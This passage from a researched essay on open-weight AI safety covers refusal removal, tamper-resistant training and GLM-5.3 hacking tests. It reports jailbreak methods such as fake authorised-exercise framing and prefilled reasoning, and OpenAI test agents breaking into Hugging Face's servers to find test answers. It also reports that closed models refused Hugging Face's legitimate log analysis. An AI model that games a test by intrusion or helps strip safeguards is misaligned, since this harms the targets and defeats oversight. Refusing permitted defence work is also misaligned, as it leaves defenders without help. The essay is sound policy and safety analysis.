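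Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, making them much smaller than the best open models. But in a shorter trial, a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights scored 0.93 after training on only 64 harmful examples, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion.

Hossain and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. A company might train a model on its customer emails and make it less safe without noticing. The company would want to know and could test for it, so public research can help here, as the many-eyes argument predicts.

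The most capable models still cost more to alter. In September 2026 Anthropic published a test of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*, a Japanese trade report, says that Anthropic spent about $4,400 on some 2,200 hours of processor time to remove the refusals. The altered model refused 2%, 3% and 12% of requests on three standard tests. It did as well as the original in science and lost at most a few percent on part of the cybersecurity evaluation. The cost was more than twenty times what Lermen's team spent, and a model of this class needs far more hardware than a laptop to run. These requirements would deter a curious teenager, but probably not an organised criminal group. Once one person has altered a model and uploaded the result, everybody else can download it without paying to alter it themselves.

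### Counting altered models

NPR found more than 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. Researchers at NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre, told NPR that these models now outnumbered models with safeguards removed in other ways. Stokel-Walker's July count of more than 6,500 also includes models with labels such as "uncensored", so it doesn't show that the number has grown since May. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of altered versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss alone had appeared.

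Philipp Emanuel Weidmann developed the tool that the Financial Times used. He told the newspaper that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with it since its release in 2025 and had downloaded those models 13 million times. He also said that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of the model's release. These are his own claims, and he wants the tool to succeed.

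| Figure | Source | Whose count |
|---|---|---|
| More than 6,000 abliterated models, about 600 in 2024 | NPR, May 2026 | Listings on Hugging Face |
| More than 6,500 models with any of several labels | Transformer, for July 2026 | Listings on Hugging Face |
| More than 3,500 models made with one tool | Financial Times, May 2026 | The toolmaker |
| 13 million downloads of those models | Financial Times, May 2026 | The toolmaker |

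All these counts are hard to interpret. People often upload the same altered model in several compressed sizes, each with its own page. One person may download a model many times, and automated systems download models too. But nobody can count the models that people alter and keep to themselves. The figures still show that altered models are easy to find and that demand for them has grown quickly.

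Hugging Face can remove altered models, and it sometimes does. Its rules prohibit models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that the uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. Another altered version by the same person stayed up, though users had to accept conditions to download it. The company did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed one and not others. The rules are hard to apply partly because a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for attacks.

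Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could alter a model themselves, but he thinks it matters that Hugging Face distributes already altered models to everyone. This distribution does seem to matter for people with little skill or money, though it matters less for small models, which anyone can now alter at home in minutes.

Weidmann objects to all trained refusals, which he calls censorship. He told NPR that a few companies decide what is acceptable for everybody else, and that letting only the powerful have models without refusals would entrench their power. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, make a milder version of this argument. They list among the benefits of open weights that people other than the developer can decide how a model should behave. They add that refusals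 can obstruct research, such as when social scientists want a model to imitate abusive language online. Security researchers and police also use altered models, and Perplexity used the same freedom to make R1 1776. No technical feature of the weights distinguishes a refusal that protects the public from one that protects a government.

### What is known about harm

Counts of models and downloads don't show what people do with them. Two security companies, SentinelOne and Censys, conducted an unusually large study of this. They spent 293 days observing computers that ran open-weight models through Ollama and were reachable from the internet. Reuters reported in January 2026, in a story carried by Newsmax, that they found hundreds of cases where somebody had explicitly removed a model's safeguards.

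For about a quarter of the models, the researchers could also read the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. They judged that 7.5% of these prompts could enable harmful activity. Models with such prompts made up a little under 2% of all those observed, although some of the other models presumably had similar instructions that the researchers could not see. The prompts they identified may never have enabled any harm. The survey also missed every model on a computer that wasn't exposed to the internet, and a careful criminal would use such a computer.

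Many of the exposed computers may mainly endanger their owners. The researchers warned that hackers could take over such a machine and use its model to write spam or phishing messages at the owner's expense. This is an ordinary security problem that the owner wants fixed and can fix by blocking access from the internet, whichever model is installed.

Documented cases of criminal interest are mostly anecdotes. WXXI News reports that someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, one user asked how to get a model to help with scam calls, and another recommended Weidmann's tool. These people were asking for help or boasting, and the report traces no completed attack to an altered model. After watching a demonstration, Andy Ogles, a Republican congressman, said such software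 could help people "build weapons of mass destruction". Such a demonstration shows that a model will answer, but not that the answer would work.

Samuel Hunter of NCITE was more worried that some altered models he saw in testing responded to a plan for violence with cheerful encouragement, which might push an isolated person closer to acting. A search engine gives the same person information without praising the plan. Nobody seems to have measured how often such encouragement has this effect.

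There is better evidence that criminals sell access to models. Casper and colleagues cite work by Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks, who in 2025 examined two chatbots sold under the name WormGPT. One ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The other ran on Grok, a closed model from xAI, with instructions that bypassed its safeguards. xAI could cut off the Grok service once it knew about it, but Mistral had no way to cut off the one running on Mixtral.

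Such thin evidence is unsurprising. Closed providers can search their records for misuse, but the developer of an open-weight model has no records of what people do with their copies. A phishing email also usually contains no sign of which model was used to write it. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that altered models do little harm, and it is no evidence that they do a lot of harm.

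### Marginal risk in 2024 and 2026

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a way to reason about this without complete records. They wanted anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to show the models' marginal risk compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. Under their framework, the person making the claim identifies a specific threat, describes the existing risk and defences, gives evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions behind the analysis.

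In one of the Financial Times' examples, its altered Llama stated the lethal dose of ricin, a poison. Standard toxicology references contain this figure, so a would-be poisoner could have found it in a library. Detailed help with a step that normally requires an expert would be more useful to a poisoner.

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed studies of seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and scams, and found that most did not clearly assess marginal risk. They wrote that the evidence was insufficient and that the answer would change as models improved. They did not conclude that the risk was low in general. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, such as Meta and Hugging Face, though many were academics. Four of them later joined Casper in describing the unsolved problems of open-weight safety.

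The answer has changed most in cybersecurity. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues could point to experience with earlier tools to explain why the marginal risk from automated bug-finding was low. By July 2026 NIST had judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable in cybersecurity as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. GLM-5.3 followed in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), its developer, Z.ai, considered GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls.

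Anthropic then tested what an attacker could do with the published model. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts on a set of known flaws in Google's Chrome browser. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected defenders, did so in 56. The difference could be due to chance. On a second set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. The release of GLM-5.3 therefore gave the public a capability that earlier open models and at least one strong closed model lacked.

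In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also tried to get harmful help from GLM-5.3 in simulated tests. Pretending the task was an authorised security exercise worked 64% of the time. Writing part of the model's reasoning for it worked 92% of the time, and the version with its refusals removed complied every time. The attacks did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. This comparison favours Anthropic somewhat, because outsiders can't remove Claude's refusals without its weights, and the safeguards include Anthropic's own filters. But attackers face the same difference, so it is relevant to what the release of GLM-5.3 added.

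Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, but its researchers acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people secure their systems. Fasano and colleagues quote CAISI, which had reached a similar view of those abilities twelve days earlier and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The model's abilities are therefore fairly well established.

These tests supply much of the evidence that Kapoor and colleagues had found missing on one step, whether an open model adds to what attackers can do, but less on the others. The Chrome flaws were already known, so a user with an up-to-date browser was presumably safe from many of the attacks. In a separate session, however, GLM-5.3 worked with human researchers to find unknown flaws in a browser and chained them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. Defenders had already spent months using Mythos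 Preview to look for such flaws, and by Anthropic's count had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Nobody has yet measured how many attacks this head start prevented or how many GLM-5.3 has made possible.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it, and the results suggested at most a small increase in biological risk. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged the risk by its own rules and that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models within weeks without comparable tests.

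### Training that resists tampering

Users can switch off a filter, so any defence has to be in the weights. Casper and colleagues write that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. They see the aim of *tamper resistance* as making this hard enough that fewer people manage it. A useful measure is therefore how much further training a safeguard survives, which researchers count in steps. In each step, the attacker's software shows the model a batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly.

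The best-known method is TAR, which Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, then adjusts the weights to make the attack less effective. The researchers tested 26 fine-tuning attacks on safeguards against biological misuse and 24 each on safeguards against chemical and cyber misuse, usually with 500 steps per attack. Most attacks broke older safeguards. TAR did considerably better, but they reported that its resistance varied when attackers used fine-tuning methods that need less compute, or training speeds, that the simulation had not covered.

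An attacker can choose those methods. When Hossain and colleagues tested the version of TAR that its developers had published, they searched for the best attack instead of using a fixed list. The worst harm score was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the ordinary model, so TAR did help. But even before any attack, the protected model answered only 18% of questions correctly on the general test, compared with about 45% for the unprotected model. Only eight points of that gap came from failing to give answers in the required format. A developer would be unlikely to release a model that had lost so much ability, and an attacker would gain little from altering it.

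ReFAT, a defence based on the refusal direction, also failed to prevent effective tampering. Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defences from their published descriptions, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. Booster gave the best result, but only against a deliberately weak attacker, limited to 64 steps and to data that was 2% harmful. With careful tuning, it lowered one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 against this attacker, but scores stayed at 0.82 or higher against a full-strength attack.

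This gap between developers' own tests and independent ones is common. Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, observed that papers on such defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best of them survive several hundred. The *International AI Safety Report* similarly finds that fewer than 100 examples can be enough for attackers to reverse *unlearning*, which is meant to make a finished model forget a subject.

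### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

All of these methods are meant to block access to knowledge that the model already has. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. An attacker would then have to teach the model the subject, which takes much more data than training it to stop refusing.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtering dangerous material out of training data makes models harder to misuse. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on data filtered to remove documents about biological threats. They then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (fragments of text) about those threats. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models with the usual later-stage defences, and their unrelated abilities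 did not noticeably suffer. Casper and colleagues add that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, although it also removed many harmless documents.

This defence is limited because a model can use information it has never memorised. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous facts supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. An attacker who can find the right documents can therefore get around some of the protection without fine-tuning.

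OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues report that Wallace's team found the filtering ineffective. Companies rarely publish how much data they removed or how, so it is hard to say why the results differ. The filter may have missed too much, or a larger model may have used related science to work out what was missing. Much of gpt-oss's improvement in biology also came from giving it a web browser and removing its refusals, which is consistent with the weakness O'Brien's team had found.

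Casper and colleagues conclude from the existing studies that filtering works best for whole areas of science and poorly for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply. They leave open whether it can work for hacking, because the knowledge needed to attack a program is so close to the knowledge needed to write or defend one. If it can't, the most promising defence is unavailable for the ability that makes GLM-5.3 worrying. A developer also may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

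A related approach is to keep the knowledge but store it separately from the rest of the model. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a study from Anthropic, Igor Shilov and colleagues trained a small model so that what it learned about biology collected in a designated part of the weights, which they could then delete. In principle, a developer could give the complete model to vetted laboratories and publish the version without that part, without training two models. Restoring the deleted knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after a leading unlearning method. But the model had only 254 million weights and had learned from Wikipedia, so the result is weak evidence about whether the method would work on a model thousands of times larger.

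| Defence | Attack in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TAR, its developers' tests | Up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, usually 500 steps | Better than older safeguards, but uneven |
| TAR, tests by Hossain and colleagues | Best of nine attacks, 40 settings each | Harm score of 0.76 instead of 0.88, with a large loss of ability |
| Booster, tests by Hossain and colleagues | 64 steps, 2% harmful data | Harm score as low as 0.07 on one model |
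| Booster, same tests | Full-strength fine-tuning | Harm scores of at least 0.82 |
| Unlearning, studies cited in the *International AI Safety Report* | Fewer than 100 examples | Reversed |
| Data filtering, O'Brien and colleagues | 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens | Held out over ten times as long as later-stage defences |
| Separable knowledge, Shilov and colleagues | Fine-tuning to restore deleted biology | Seven times as many steps as with unlearning |

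Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved problems in five groups: filtering, tamper-resistant training, better tests of tampering, staged release, and methods for tracing altered models after release. Better tracing would also help researchers gather the missing evidence about harm, because they could at least tell which models people were using.

Almost all of this research depends on open weights. Hossain and colleagues worked with models from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, and they could test TAR independently because its developers had published the protected model. O'Brien and colleagues likewise released their filtered models so that others could test them. Public review is working here much as Raymond described. Outsiders have found that many proposed defences are weaker than their inventors believed, and have published tools for checking future ones.

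A better defence can only protect models that nobody has released yet, so anyone who wanted a model that helps with hacking without refusing could keep using GLM-5.3.

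## The 2026 Hugging Face attack: open-weight models in defence

The July letter's signatories also argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and they expect open weights to supply them. This argument doesn't depend on anyone reading or repairing a model. The signatories already had an example in an attack earlier that month.

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for answers to the test. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the agents' models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which is closed, and an internal prototype.

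### What the open model did

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that the company's own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort through security records, detected the intrusion from several signals combined. Staff then had to work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. Most of the attempted actions had failed, but an investigator can't know in advance which ones, and any exposed password has to be replaced.

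The staff first tried to have closed models read the log through the developers' commercial services, but safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, "refused a large part of that work", according to a later Hugging Face report that Forlini quotes.

The staff switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran it on Hugging Face's own servers. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, map the credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. None of the credentials in the log left the company's systems.

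Hugging Face saved days by using AI agents, and a closed model that agreed to do the work might have been just as fast. GLM-5.2's advantages were its availability and privacy. Hugging Face doesn't say how much time it lost to the refusals before switching models.

It is also disputed whether GLM-5.2 helped to stop the attack or only to investigate it. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* quotes Yacine Jernite, head of machine learning at Hugging Face, who told CNBC that the company had used the model to analyse the attack and contain it very quickly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel read OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, and saw no evidence that open models had provided significant defence in real time. ChinaTalk agrees.

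The two accounts may be compatible. Containment includes replacing stolen credentials, which can continue after the attacker's last action and requires knowing which ones were stolen. OpenAI writes that Hugging Face had already begun containment and reconstruction with open-source models when the two companies' teams made contact. Even so, the headlines that credited a Chinese model with saving an American company went further than the evidence.

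The case supports the letter's conclusion better than its reasoning. The signatories want defenders to have models that match the attackers', but GLM-5.2 was probably weaker than the models it was used to investigate, since one of those was a prototype that OpenAI described as more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading a log of an attack is presumably easier than carrying out the attack, so a somewhat weaker model that would do the work was more useful than a stronger one that refused.

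### Closed weights and blocked defenders

Keeping the weights closed did not prevent the attack. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch what people do with it, but here OpenAI was running the model itself and apparently missed what was happening. Forlini cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's employees began to see signs of the escape on the weekend of 18 July, after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. Controlling the weights did help afterwards, because it let OpenAI deactivate and encrypt the prototype.

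The refusals are hard to fix because the text of a request doesn't show who is asking. Suppose the log contains a scrambled command that copies a server's passwords. An investigator might ask a model to unscramble it and explain what it does, but so might a criminal who has found the same command and wants to reuse it. A model that accepts users' word for who they are is easy to fool. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* notes that attackers in recent breaches had tricked models by presenting their requests as legitimate defence work, which made developers wary of loosening their safeguards.

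Hugging Face advised defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own servers before an incident, but added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its co-founder Clement Delangue went much further on X, writing that defenders everywhere needed more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and Nvidia, which has since bought the company, sells the chips that run them.

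David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, also generalised from the attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as seeing "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue." He cited Kimi K3, which had fixed 15 security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. That number came from one developer who had used the model.

Neither story shows that publishing weights helps defenders on balance, because nobody has compared the incidents in which open models helped defenders with the attacks they made possible. Victims have good reason to describe a successful investigation, but attackers rarely disclose which model they used. Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to use an open model, because it is an AI company with its own servers and staff who know how to run large models. The site it was defending hosts thousands of models whose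 safeguards people have removed. Stokel-Walker quotes George Kurtz, the chief executive of CrowdStrike, who told a conference that frontier capability was now available to anyone, "regardless of intent, with no guardrails". Kurtz sells protection against such attacks, but his point follows from the same fact that helped Hugging Face, which is that GLM-5.2 works for anyone who downloads it.

### Access for verified defenders

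Developers of closed models can check who a customer is instead of trying to judge each request. On 21 July OpenAI announced that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme. The Record reports that members can use OpenAI's frontier models without the restrictive filters. SC Media identifies the programme as Trusted Access for Cyber and names a comparable one at Anthropic, Project Glasswing.

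Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, told CNA that this was the right direction. He thought the American developers should keep their safeguards but replace uniform refusals with "controlled capability allocation", so that what a model will do depends on who is using it. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, said that if safeguards restrict legitimate defenders while attackers can get capable models elsewhere, the defenders are at a disadvantage that will grow as open models improve.

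Verified access would have solved Hugging Face's immediate problem if the company had joined beforehand, but OpenAI admitted it only after the attack. A hospital that discovers an intrusion can't wait for a developer to review its application. The developer also decides who qualifies, and small organisations may find it hard to prove that they are defenders. Members still have to send their logs, including any passwords in them, to an outside company. Nobody at Hugging Face knew yet that the agents attacking it belonged to one of the companies it might have turned to for help.

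### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models are well behind closed ones, developers can give vetted defenders the best tools first, and the defenders have time to use them before everyone else gets something similar. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured this delay at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

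The researchers used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. The tasks range from ones a technically minded novice could solve to ones that normally need more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task.

The second was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled.

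| Open model | Closest closed model on short tasks | Result on the simulated network | Cost of a full network run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | About $1.19 |

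The network results are weaker evidence, because AISI has only a few such simulations. A model may stall because it can't carry out a particular attack or because it loses track of a long plan, and the scores don't show which. The simulated networks also have no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-defended company. However, AISI made little effort to draw out the open models' full abilities, and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them.

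Safeguards barely hindered the tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, the researchers asked again. This would help both an investigator in Hugging Face's position and an attacker.

AISI also warned that its figures did not predict whether open models would match the large jump in ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Later tests gave mixed results. AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a benchmark based on 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. But GLM-5.3, released in August, nearly matched Mythos Preview on Anthropic's main set of Chrome flaws. On that one set, the public got access to similar ability about four months after the defenders Anthropic had selected.

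A short delay gives defenders with access to the best closed models less time to prepare, but it means that defenders without access, like Hugging Face in July, can download a better model.

### Who can run the largest models

Anyone can download GLM-5.2, but few people have the hardware to run it. SiliconANGLE reports that it has about 753 billion weights. At one byte per weight, the weights alone take up roughly 750 gigabytes of memory, while the smaller gpt-oss model runs on a laptop with 16. A small company could use a more compressed version, rent servers, or pay a host to run the model. If it used a host, it would again be sending its logs outside the company, though it could at least choose where they go.

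Using an open model through its developer's service is fairly cheap. AISI calculated the costs in its table from the developers' advertised prices. The same network run cost about $85 on either version of Claude Opus. On short tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. But a company that sends its logs to Z.ai's servers gives up the privacy that Hugging Face valued, and it has to accept Z.ai's rules about what the service will answer.

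Attackers pay the same low prices, but only when they attack. Following Hugging Face's advice to have a vetted model ready in advance would be an ongoing cost for every potential target, and most of them will never need the model for an incident this large. Organisations could share that cost, for instance by using a security firm that keeps such a model running for all its clients.

### How fast defenders can act

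A head start of four months is useful only if defenders can fix what they find within that time. Hugging Face could do so because it owned the affected machines. Within days it had closed the route the attacker had used, rebuilt the compromised servers and replaced the stolen credentials. Companies that write software for other people are slower, because their customers also have to install the fix. The 92 days between the Bleeding Llama report and the public warning would have used up three of the four months.

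A head start is worth even less if AI keeps speeding up the search for flaws more than their repair. AISI's practical advice is modest, repeating the recommendation of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that organisations get the basics of security right and use AI in their own defence.

### Security tools and viruses

CISA is optimistic about publishing tools that both attackers and defenders can use. It writes that security professionals have debated open-source hacking tools for decades, and that most now think the benefit to defenders outweighs the harm. One reason is that attackers will often get such tools even if nobody publishes them.

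For example, a program that scans computers for a known flaw can help a criminal find victims, but an administrator can run it on every machine in the company and patch the vulnerable ones the same afternoon. The administrator has a list of the machines and permission to change them, which the criminal lacks. The tool therefore helps the defender more, as long as a patch exists and somebody installs it.

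CISA presents this consensus as professional opinion and cites no measurements. It thinks the lesson extends to AI, though it admits that nobody can anticipate everything people will do with the technology. The lesson reasonably extends to a model that helps an administrator find and fix flaws. It is less certain to apply to a model that can plan and carry out much of an attack by itself, because older tools still needed a skilled operator. CISA also argues that attackers will get the tools anyway, but this argument is weaker for large models because only a few companies can train something like GLM-5.3, whereas a lone programmer can write a scanner.

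Amodei's example is a threat that defenders couldn't patch quickly. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon in a short time and with widely available materials. He writes that defending against it would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. Unlike a software patch, which a company can copy to a million computers at almost no cost, a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time. A better model would help defenders shorten only some of those stages.

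He presents this as a worry about future models. OpenAI's tests suggested that gpt-oss, a 2025 model, added little biological risk, and making a weapon takes laboratory work as well as knowledge. But if a later model gave a novice enough help, the argument from security tools would not apply, because it assumes that the people under attack can repair the weakness before many of them are hurt.

Cybersecurity and biology are hard to separate, because a general model that helps a company investigate a break-in may also contain detailed knowledge of biological viruses. A developer that wants to help cyber defenders can try to filter biology out of the training data, and filtering looks more promising for biology than for hacking. Defence is also slowest in biology, while cyber defenders can at least use a model's hacking knowledge to find and patch their own flaws.
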